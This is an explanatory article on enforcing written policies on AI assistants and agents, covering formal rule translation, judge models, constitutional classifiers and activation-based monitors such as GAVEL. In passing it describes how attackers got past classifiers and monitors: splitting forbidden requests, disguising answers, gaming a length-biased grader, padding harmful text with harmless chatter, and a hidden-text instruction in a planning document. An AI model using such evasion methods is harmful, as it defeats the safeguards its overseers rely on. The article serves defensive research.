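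The solver is useful when several rules interact. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. With the 40% senior discount alone, the price is $35.75, which is more than the senior has. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, although using them caps the discount at 25%. With 15 credits, the total falls to $35.34, which the senior can afford. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver returned "satisfiable", with one case in which the visitor uses credits and gets in and another in which the visitor does not.

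### "If" or "if and only if"

The sentence about 30 days has at least two possible translations. In the notation that AWS uses, the operator comes first and `=>` means "if the first part is true, so is the second":

```
If:              (=> (<= daysSincePurchase 30) isRefundable)
If and only if:  (= isRefundable (<= daysSincePurchase 30))
```

Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "You bought it 45 days ago, so you can have a refund." The premise is `daysSincePurchase = 45` and the claim is `isRefundable = true`.

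Under the first rule, the condition is false because 45 is more than 30, so `isRefundable` may be true or false. The answer does not contradict the rule, and the verdict is "satisfiable". Under the second rule, `isRefundable` must have the same truth value as "45 is at most 30", so it must be false. The answer contradicts the rule, and the verdict is "invalid".

The solver is right both times. Most customers would probably understand the sentence as a limit, but it does not contain the word "only", so a literal translation gives the first rule. AWS also recommends the if-then form for most rules, and to express the limit in that form, the shop needs a second rule that items bought more than 30 days ago are not refundable. According to HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of AWS guidance, a verdict of "satisfiable" where the tester expected "invalid"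 can mean that a rule is missing or too permissive.

The mistake lets a false promise reach the customer if the shop's software blocks only answers judged invalid. If the software sends only answers judged valid, it stops this answer under either translation.

"If and only if" can also be wrong. Suppose another page of the rulebook allows 90 days for faulty goods. For a faulty kettle bought 45 days ago, one rule now denies a refund and the other allows it, so the verdict is "impossible" even if the assistant's answer was correct. An and colleagues encountered this problem with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not take a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. The translation turned both into unconditional rules, and the service returned "impossible" for a correct answer about denied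 boarding.

Other errors can make the service approve a false answer. If a model had written 60 days instead of 30 in the refund rule, the solver would have proved that the customer with the 45-day-old kettle can have a refund. The three-way comparison would not reveal the error, because all three models translate the answer for use with the same faulty rule.

Missing variables have a similar effect. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may count as valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service should list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so the developer's software has to check that list even when the verdict is "valid".

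Tests find such errors only if they cover the right cases. Both versions of the 30-day rule return "valid" for a ten-day-old purchase, and only a test with an older purchase distinguishes them. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls, cites work in which a verifier looks for incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%, where soundness is the share of all decisions that were not false approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report recall, the share of valid answers that the checker approved, which was 14.9%.

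The test used ConditionalQA, a collection of questions whose answers often depend on stated conditions, with 59 source documents. The researchers took 377 valid answers and added 186 that were not valid. They made most of these by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. Each system judged every answer three times, which gave 1,131 decisions about valid answers and 558 about the others:

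| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Share of approvals that were right | Soundness as AWS defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Judge model, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Judge model, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 97.1% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% | 99.9% |

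AWS's checker left 962 of the 1,131 valid answers unconfirmed. When it approved an answer, it was wrong about one time in 18, compared with one in 14 for the judge model with extended thinking. Its higher soundness therefore comes largely from approving fewer answers. LINC, an academic system that also translates text into logic, was even more cautious and failed to produce a verdict in 696 cases.

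No one had corrected the translated rulebooks for this test, so a customer who corrects theirs might get better results. But An and colleagues caution that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes real models make.

They argue that an unconfirmed answer is not a failure, because a model can revise it or a person can take over. In a test with policies from six businesses, the service initially approved 9% of answers. A model then revised the rest using the service's feedback, and after three rounds the service had approved 46%. This figure relies on the service's own verdicts. A more independent test used 14 ConditionalQA questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable. After up to ten rounds of revision, AWS's checker approved an answer to one of them, while four methods based on judge models each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

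### What human review adds

The Ryanair study measured the effect of correcting a translation by hand. An and colleagues wrote 62 test cases, of which 44 were valid, and compared the automatic translation with one that a person had revised:

| Translation | Valid answers approved (of 44) | Other answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 11 | 2 |
| Revised by a person | 20 | 0 |

The revision took several hours and removed both false approvals, but the checker still failed to confirm more than half of the valid answers. It approved none of the 18 invalid answers. This is weak evidence, because a checker that wrongly approves 10% of invalid answers would make no mistake on 18 of them about 15% of the time. The reviewer had also used some of the test cases during the revision, and only about a third were new.

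Besides correcting errors, the reviewer also chose between possible readings of the policy. For example, the policy says passengers may get a refund for delays of at least five hours, but does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies. A model can translate either reading faithfully, but only the airline can decide which one it meant.

### Evidence from outside AWS

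There appears to be no independent test of the service's accuracy. ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* reports the reaction of Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, when AWS announced the service in 2024. He called it useful for narrow domains with known rules but no "silver bullet" against false statements. He also asked why a company would not simply give the rules to the model that writes the answers.

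An and colleagues tested a related idea by giving the translated rules to a judge model. With the original document, the judge approved 304 valid answers and 26 that were not valid. It was stricter with only the translated rules, approving 259 valid answers and 18 others, and more lenient with both the document and the rules, approving 358 and 37.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a way to detect bad translations. A model translates a statement into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the software tries to find and repair the faulty step. The method needs no human-labelled answers, but agreement is only evidence of a faithful translation. A model that translates the 30-day rule as "if" could translate that logic back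 into the original sentence and then make the same choice again. Amster and colleagues' claimcheck, which compares the back-translation with the original request, has a similar weakness when both are ambiguous in the same way.

AWS now also uses automated reasoning to check agents' actions. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), its new Greenlight service has a model draft rules from company documents, flags rules that conflict, and checks an agent's tool calls against the approved ones. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation", ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports. This can be true only of the formal rules. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, another AWS representative says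 the proof covers only the rules and system the customer has specified. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes checking whether a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem.

### Policy→Tests: comparing rules with human extractions

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) measure the translation itself in *Executable Governance for AI*. Their pipeline, Policy→Tests, turns documents such as the EU AI Act into structured rules. A model reads one paragraph at a time and fills in a form for each rule, recording who must comply, the requirement, the conditions, the exceptions and the evidence that would show compliance. A judge model looks for problems, and another model makes small repairs. The software then merges duplicates, and a solver can check for contradictions between rules.

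The form is only partly formal because it records the conditions, exceptions and requirement in ordinary English. Someone could record "Items bought within 30 days are refundable" without deciding whether it means "if" or "if and only if". Whoever turns the form into an executable check still has to make that choice.

To measure faithfulness, two people independently extracted rules from each passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Datla and colleagues then compared the pipeline's rules with this reference:

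| Document | Passages with at least one matching rule | Similarity of the fields, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 55% | 0.24 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 71% | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 76% | 0.26 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 75% | 0.30 |

The middle column shows only whether the pipeline produced a rule for the right passage. The last column is closer to a test of meaning, and its scores are low. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that the rules closely match strong human baselines. The scores in the last column are also uncertain, because a language model rated the similarity of most fields and the human annotators disagreed about some of them.

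A stronger model helped in a separate comparison. GPT-5-mini covered 93% of passages with a similarity of 0.36, and the judge and repair steps raised these figures to 94% and 0.39. With GPT-4o-mini, the same steps reduced coverage from 89% to 80% and the similarity of the requirements from 0.40 to 0.27, although overall similarity rose slightly.

Datla and colleagues report recurring errors in which the pipeline drops qualifiers, mishandles nested exceptions, misses conditions stated in another passage, and blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". For the shop, confusing "may" with "shall" could turn "we may refund opened items" into a promise.

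They also tested whether the rules change an assistant's behaviour by filtering its output with three rules extracted from HIPAA, a US law on medical privacy. The share of 60 prompts that led to violations fell from 34% to 5%. But a judge model counted violations of the extracted rules, so the test would not have revealed a rule that misstated the law. Running the pipeline on the four documents cost about $20, while an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule.

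### From agent instructions to Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for rules about who may do what. A Cedar engine applies these rules exactly, so the remaining question is again whether the rules match the source text. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and written policies.

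Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules, and two critics check them. The first is a set of ordinary programs that check the syntax, confirm that every name exists in the tool definitions, and look for contradictions and rules that have no effect. The second is a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compares the rules with the original text. Both send any problems they flag back to Gemini 3 Pro for another attempt.

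The syntax checker would accept either version of the 30-day rule, so only the judge model could notice that the shop meant the other one. It might miss the error, because *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain access policies fluently but cannot reason precisely enough about what the policies permit. In the hardest part of the paper's user study, human reviewers judged policy changes correctly only 39% of the time without help, but 93% of the time with a tool that computes exactly which requests a policy allows and summarises them.

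Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Another research group had written the policy with GPT-5.2 and hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded checks do, but they don't say how much more or report that a person compared each Cedar rule with its source. To evaluate the rules, they replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the rules would have blocked. In one set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 91, including all 89 in which the agent tried to add something to a record.

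They treat the high block rate as a sign of broad coverage. Many of the blocks may be correct, because the policy requires the user's confirmation before every change and the recorded agents may not have asked for it. But rules that forbid every change would achieve the same 89 out of 89.

The published rules and their comments show several departures from the text:

- The policy tells the agent to ask whether a duplicate entry is intended. The Cedar rule forbids all duplicates.
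- The policy allows the agent to repeat a failed write if it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. The Cedar rule forbids every repeat.
- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records, a number that Mondl and colleagues chose themselves.

Combining rules from two sources causes another problem. The policy forbids marking an order as urgent ("stat") unless the user asked for it. Mondl and colleagues also had a model copy rules from the other group's software, one of which requires any stated priority to be "stat". Together, the two rules block an ordinary order marked "routine". An order with no stated priority satisfies both rules, so a search for contradictions could miss the problem.

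Some Cedar rules also depend on facts that other software extracts from the conversation. That software searches the messages for words such as "rush" and "asap" to decide whether the user asked for urgency. The Cedar engine applies its rule exactly to whatever this search returns, so it might permit an urgent order when a message says "no rush".

The Cedar rules leave out four sections of the policy, including those on how the agent presents itself and how it frames clinical reasoning. According to the comments, enforcing these sections would require running a classifier on the agent's text.

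## Judging text against a written policy with another model

The sections that Mondl and colleagues left out of their Cedar rules have no formal test, and neither does a rule such as "do not give dangerous medical advice". Suppose the shop adds this rule, and a customer writes that steam from a kettle has scalded a child's hand. Searching the answer for forbidden words would not separate "Put butter on it", which breaks the rule, from "Don't put butter on it", which follows it. The shop also cannot declare a logical variable for every injury and treatment a customer might mention, so it needs a judge model.

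Developers build judge models in two ways. A policy-reading judge receives the written rules together with each text. A trained classifier has already learned from examples of permitted and forbidden text that another model generated from the rules, so it does not need the rules when it runs.

The difference matters most when the policy changes. If the shop decides that the assistant should not discuss injuries at all, it can edit the policy-reading judge's instructions, and the next verdict will use the new text. With a trained classifier, the shop has to generate new examples, retrain, and reset the score above which the classifier blocks an answer. Either way, the shop should test the result before relying on it.

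NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from 2023, popularised programmable rules for chatbots. Developers use a small language called Colang to describe how conversations should go, and they add checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Some checks use a language model to judge whether a message complies with a written policy.

### Reading the policy every time

OpenAI trained two open models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, to judge text against a written policy. The developer supplies the policy at the time of use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Each model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then labels the text.

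OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the labels for all of them were right:

| Model | Every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal judge | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
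| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the special training | 32.5% |

The scoring makes these figures lower than the judges' accuracy on a single policy. With ten policies and independent errors, a judge that was right 93% of the time on each would score 48%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. The special training clearly helped, and it let a 20-billion-parameter model match gpt-5-thinking.

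OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and uses a lot of computing power. For its own products, the company uses smaller classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. The shop's customer might then read the advice about butter before the verdict arrived.

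The judge's written reasoning helps staff understand a verdict, but it can contain invented content, including wording that does not reflect the policy it was given.

### Google's example of unreleased results

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, use a judge that reads the policy to check an agent's tool calls. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, when the agent's model proposes a call, a gateway sends the judge the call, the conversation, the list of tools and the company's rules in plain English. Unlike AWS's checker, the software does not translate the rules into a formal language. The judge tests whether the call fits what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If the call fails either test, the software replaces it with a denial message.

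Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* recounts Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule says that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com until the company announces its earnings, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester’s seniority". The example has three cases:

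| Proposed action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allowed | The email complies with the rule |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Denied | The rule forbids these recipients |
| Delete the drafts in a folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Denied | The user did not ask for it |

An ordinary program could check the recipients' addresses, but it would struggle to decide whether an email reveals the results. "Margins came in well above what we told you in May" contains no figures but might still break the rule. The third case also depends on meaning, because the software has to compare the deletion with the user's request.

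Google warns that the verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at the company, recommends reviewing them in dry run mode first and keeping other controls in place. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, dry run mode logs each verdict and its reason without blocking anything. In a sample log entry, checking one refund used 1,859 tokens.

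The judge, like the assistant, can apply a rule only if its input contains the relevant facts. Sehrawat therefore advises developers to put details such as the earnings date in the agent's instructions.

Statements in the conversation can also mislead the judge. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation documents an approval, though nothing in the example confirms that the vice president gave it. If the shop enforced its approval rule this way instead of checking for a record of approval, a customer might get a $300 refund by claiming that a manager had agreed to it.

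Google advises developers to write rules with specific limits, such as "$50", because language models handle these better than words such as "reasonable". But an ordinary program can enforce such a limit, and the rules that most need a judge model are the hardest to state that precisely. This product also would not help in the scalded-hand example, since it checks only tool calls, not the conversation.

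### Training a classifier from the rules

Anthropic uses trained classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to turn written rules, which they call a constitution, into such a classifier:

1. The constitution lists permitted topics as well as forbidden ones. For chemistry, it permits explaining school-level material and forbids explaining how to obtain restricted chemicals.
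2. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for both lists.
3. Software produces variations, for example by translating or rephrasing them, and another model generates attempted attacks.
4. Developers train one classifier on the users' messages and another on the model's answers, adding ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

The answer classifier updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score gets too high, so unlike Google's judge, it can work while the user is reading.

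Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the safeguards that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

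The improved version was practical, but its test was automated. The test used a constitution about chemical weapons and 5,681 attack attempts of kinds left out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of attacks on its own and 95% with the classifiers. With the classifiers, it refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

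Sharma and colleagues also compared trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted to act as a judge in three ways, one of which included 32 examples. Although the classifiers were trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, they blocked more attacks and caused fewer extra refusals than any of these judges. They also used less computing power.

### The latest version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could still get past the older design. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new classifier therefore reads the question and the answer together.

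To save computing power, a lightweight classifier first screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. In the final version, this classifier uses the guarded model's activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

The researchers again paid people to attack each system. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

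| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is large and well supported. The gain in detection is less certain because few high-risk attacks were found. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, 198,000 independent attempts would find 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading question and answer together is stronger, since the three systems that do so had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the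 two-stage system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The refusal rate in the last row comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025. It includes justified refusals, so the share of wrongly refused requests is at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the improvement over that version is much smaller. The classifier that reads activations flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the others, so a chemist would probably have a larger share of requests refused than the shop's customers would.

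These results apply to a narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. Safe and dangerous medical advice are harder to tell apart, and customers may ask about injuries far more often, so a classifier for the shop's rule might make more mistakes.

### One declaration for both designs

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* proposes a format for content rules that organisations can share and use with either design. The shop's rule might look like this:

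```yaml
risk: dangerous_medical_advice
description: Questions about treating an injury
short_reply_type: PARTIAL_RESPONSE
exception: MEDICAL_ADVICE_EXCEPTION
policy:
  reply_cannot_contain:
    - Treatments that could make the injury worse
  reply_may_contain:
    - Basic first aid from a recognised source
    - Advice to contact a doctor
```

The reply type determines how the assistant should respond, here by answering only the safe parts. The exception is a code that the surrounding software uses to identify which rule an answer has broken. Each file has a version number so an auditor can see which rules applied at a given time.

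*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* uses the example of a travel assistant to show the need for local rules. The sample policy for places where adults may drink forbids helping minors obtain beer but allows the assistant to state the legal drinking age. Another policy, for places where alcohol is illegal, forbids any information about alcoholic drinks and suggests alternatives. A separate tool compares policies and reports where one permits what the other forbids, but experts still have to review its findings.

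For enforcement, the software can convert the file into instructions for Granite Guardian 4.1, an IBM model that judges text against a written policy. The software can also generate training data. One model writes questions meant to provoke a violation, and Granite Guardian keeps only those it labels unsafe. A model then writes replies that follow the policy, and Granite Guardian keeps those it labels safe. Its labeling errors at either stage can end up in the training data.

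The format has had only small tests. Five specialists at IBM discussed 102 draft policies and reduced them to 80, mostly by merging duplicates, and a sixth person decided which to approve. Three lawyers then wrote a policy from scratch. The participants found the format intuitive but largely ignored the fields for exceptions and reply types, and the lawyers copied the files into Word to edit them.

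The paper reports no figures on how accurately a judge enforces these policies. It calls the forbidden items "hard constraints", but each is a sentence in ordinary English, so its enforcement depends on how reliably the judge interprets it.

### How judges go wrong

Other studies from 2026 tested policy-reading judges directly. Long policies are difficult for them. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested its 8-billion-parameter judge with 51 to 100 rules at a time. The judge correctly decided whether a text broke the policy in 88.4% of cases, but identified the exact set of broken rules in only 77.2%. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that judges built for custom policies were competitive on the simplest tasks but failed badly when rules depended on one another or used unfamiliar categories.

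A judge's accuracy also depends on how the policy is written. *PolicyGuard: Prompt-Configurable Semantic DLP for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), which shares only its name with Kang and colleagues' system, tested a judge that looks for leaks of confidential data. Given a full policy in ordinary language, the judge was right on 96.8% of 927 prompts. The same model's accuracy was 90.7% with the policy in JSON and 64.6% with a one-line instruction. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compared 23 models and also found that stating a rule's boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms.

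*LPG* (2026) casts doubt on whether judges follow the policy. The researchers took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%, apparently because it relied on what it had learned to consider harmful. Reordering the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Larger models may do better than these small ones, but the result undermines the main advantage of a policy-reading judge, since if the shop relaxed its medical rule, the judge might go on enforcing the old one.

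A common objection is that a judge model has the same weaknesses as the model it checks, and Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this. Two classifiers built from language models tended to score the same attacks similarly, so combining them helped only modestly. Combining one of them with the classifier that reads activations worked much better. A judge also graded the answers in Sharma and colleagues' contest, and many of the most successful participants exploited it, for example by submitting long answers that earned points through their length.

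Sharma and colleagues' main result was that classifiers made from a smaller model stopped most of the attacks that a larger model had let through. This is strong evidence that one model can usefully check another. The judge only has to be better than the assistant at recognising violations of one policy.

Even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the refund assistant sends 100,000 answers, of which 100 contain dangerous advice. The leak detector caught 96.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. At those rates, a judge would catch about 97 of the dangerous answers and flag about 3,000 harmless ones. The shop could have the assistant rewrite every flagged answer. A false alarm would then delay the answer by a few seconds instead of leaving a customer without help.

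## Writing rules over a model's internal activations: GAVEL

A judge model has to process a conversation that the assistant has already processed. A much smaller program can instead read the assistant's activations, the numbers its network produces while processing the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues' lightweight classifier does this for one fixed subject. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) detects small concepts in the activations, such as "making a threat" or "taxation", and lets the operator write a policy as logical rules that forbid certain combinations of them.

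### A detector in two dimensions

For each token, a layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers. Suppose a layer computed only two, and a developer recorded them for six short texts:

| Kind of text | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening | (4, 4), (5, 5), (6, 3) | (5, 4) |
| Harmless | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

Subtracting the harmless average from the threatening one gives (4, 2), the direction in which threats differ from harmless texts. To score a new text, the detector multiplies the text's first number by 4 and its second by 2, then adds the results. The threatening average scores 28 and the harmless one 8, so the developer might set the threshold halfway, at 18.

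A new text at (4, 3) scores 22, so the detector reports a threat. But a notice such as "Collect your parcel by Friday or we'll send it back" might be at (3, 4) and score 20, causing a false alarm. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, build detectors this way from as few as ten pairs of examples.

### From concepts to rules

GAVEL calls its concepts cognitive elements. The paper defines 23 of them, which cover instructions to the user ("click"), tasks ("create content"), behaviours ("threaten", "masquerade as human") and topics ("taxation", "payment tools"). The system works as follows:

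1. GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short texts for each element, such as threatening sentences for "threaten".
2. The monitored model receives each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising it. This gives a clearer signal than feeding in the text alone.
3. Software records activations from the middle and later layers while the model writes its revision.
4. A small neural network learns to estimate, from five tokens at a time, how probable each element is. Each training example represents one element, but the network can report several at once.
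5. During a conversation, the software notes every element whose probability passes a threshold. In the experiments, it usually kept these notes until the conversation ended.
6. An ordinary program checks the notes against the rules, which combine elements with AND, OR and NOT.

When a rule fires, the software can stop the model, replace the answer with a prepared text, or alter the activations to steer the model away from the detected behavior. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection.

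One of their rules targets scammers who have a model impersonate a tax office. In GAVEL's notation, it might read:

```
refuse if behavior:threaten AND topic:taxation
```

A scam call could then proceed like this:

| The model writes | Taxation noted | Threat noted | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm calling from the tax office." | Yes | No | Does not fire |
| "You still owe $2,000." | Yes | No | Does not fire |
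| "Pay today or the police will arrest you." | Yes | Yes | Fires |

The operator can see which rule fired and which tokens triggered each element. But the rule does not require the threat to be about the tax. Someone who asks about a tax deduction and later asks for a threatening line for a crime novel would also trigger it, even if both detectors worked perfectly.

### Changing and sharing rules

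An operator who wants a different combination of existing elements only has to edit the rule. The change is certain to take effect, whereas a judge model may keep enforcing the old rule. Sadhu and colleagues found the same problem in activation detectors. Deleting or replacing the written rule did not change the detectors' accuracy. GAVEL's rules are outside the neural network, so deleting a rule stops its alarms.

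Adding an element requires new example texts and retraining the small detector. A different language model needs its own activation recordings and detector, but the texts and rules can be reused. Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that organisations will share these texts and rules, as security teams already share rules for detecting malware and network attacks. They also provide a tool that uses language models to draft elements, texts and rules from a description.

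A borrowed rule may not suit the organization that adopts it. GAVEL's rule against e-commerce scams fires when a conversation contains personal information, a means of payment, and an instruction such as "provide" or "send". The shop's refund assistant would trigger it by asking a customer for an address and bank transfer details, so the shop would have to add another condition, such as an element for posing as a different company. The rule against election propaganda is even broader, because it forbids creating any content about electoral politics, which would include a neutral article on postal voting.

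Because the rules are readable, staff can find such problems and simple mistakes before using the rules. For example, the paper gives two versions of its phishing rule, and one lists the instruction to grant access where the other lists the instruction to provide something.

### What the experiments found

The experiments covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, reinforcing delusions and romance scams. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations, 50 of them used to set thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. The table gives averages for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

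| Method | What it reads | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations | 96% | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier | Text | 93% | 3% |
| Detector trained on whole misuse categories | Activations | 92% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text | 69% | Under 1% |

The third row is the best evidence for small concepts because its detector, like GAVEL, reads activations. The text classifiers were at a disadvantage because their developers built them for other policies. When Rozenfeld and colleagues told GPT-4 what to look for, it caught about 94% of violations, the same as GAVEL, but with more false alarms (6% against 1%).

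When attackers surrounded harmful text with harmless chatter to mislead the monitor, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. This makes sense because later text cannot erase an element that GAVEL has already recorded. None of the attacks targeted GAVEL's detectors, for example by searching for wording that conveys a threat without triggering the threat detector.

The false-alarm rate in the table is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use. GAVEL raised false alarms in 8.8% of 500 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of general chats with an assistant, compared with 3% for the detector trained on whole categories. But on a collection of everyday dialogues, GAVEL's rate was 0.8%. The false-alarm rate for the e-commerce rule also varies within the paper, from zero in the main comparison to 4% and 14% in others.

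The same texts and rules also worked with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. With Mistral-7B, detectors trained on English texts caught 86% to 98% of violations in Spanish and Mandarin across four kinds of misuse, with at most 2% false alarms.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the main test conversations, so the detectors may partly have learned its style. Tests on three outside collections avoid this problem. GAVEL, using elements and rules from the automatic tool, detected 76% of phishing examples and 91% to 98% of political risk and hate speech examples. The paper does not report false-alarm rates for these tests.

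The detector added only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B needed for each token, and it used about 150 megabytes of GPU memory.

### Exact rules over uncertain detectors

The program that evaluates a GAVEL rule makes no logical errors. If the notes contain both a threat and taxation, the tax rule fires every time. But the notes come from detectors that can be wrong, so the rule guarantees nothing about the conversation itself.

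Suppose two detectors, for concepts A and B, each catch 95% of the conversations that contain their concept and wrongly report it in 5% of the others. If their errors are independent, the rules fire at these rates:

| The conversation contains | "A and B" fires | "A or B" fires |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75% |
| Only A | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 95.25% |
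| Neither | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |

A rule that requires both concepts misses nearly one violation in ten, about twice as many as either detector alone, but it almost never fires when neither concept is present. It fires wrongly much more often on harmless conversations that contain one of them. Honest tax advice, for example, is about taxation, so one false detection of a threat is enough to trigger the rule. The false-alarm rate for such conversations is 4.75%.

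Real detectors that read the same activations probably make some of the same errors. Shared errors can only help detection here, since two detectors that each catch 95% of cases will both catch between 90% and 95%, however their errors are related. But shared errors can raise the false alarm rate when neither concept is present from 0.25% to as much as 5%.

In the comparison with GPT-4, GAVEL's tax rule caught 86% of scams, the rate expected if two independent detectors must both fire and each catches about 93%. The romance rule has three parts but caught every scam. Two of its parts can each be satisfied in more than one way, and a long conversation gives each detector many chances to fire.

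Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40.1% over ten independent checks. GAVEL checks every five tokens, so a 1,000-token conversation involves 200 checks. To falsely report an element in fewer than 1% of such conversations, a detector with independent errors could raise a false alarm in only about one check in 20,000.

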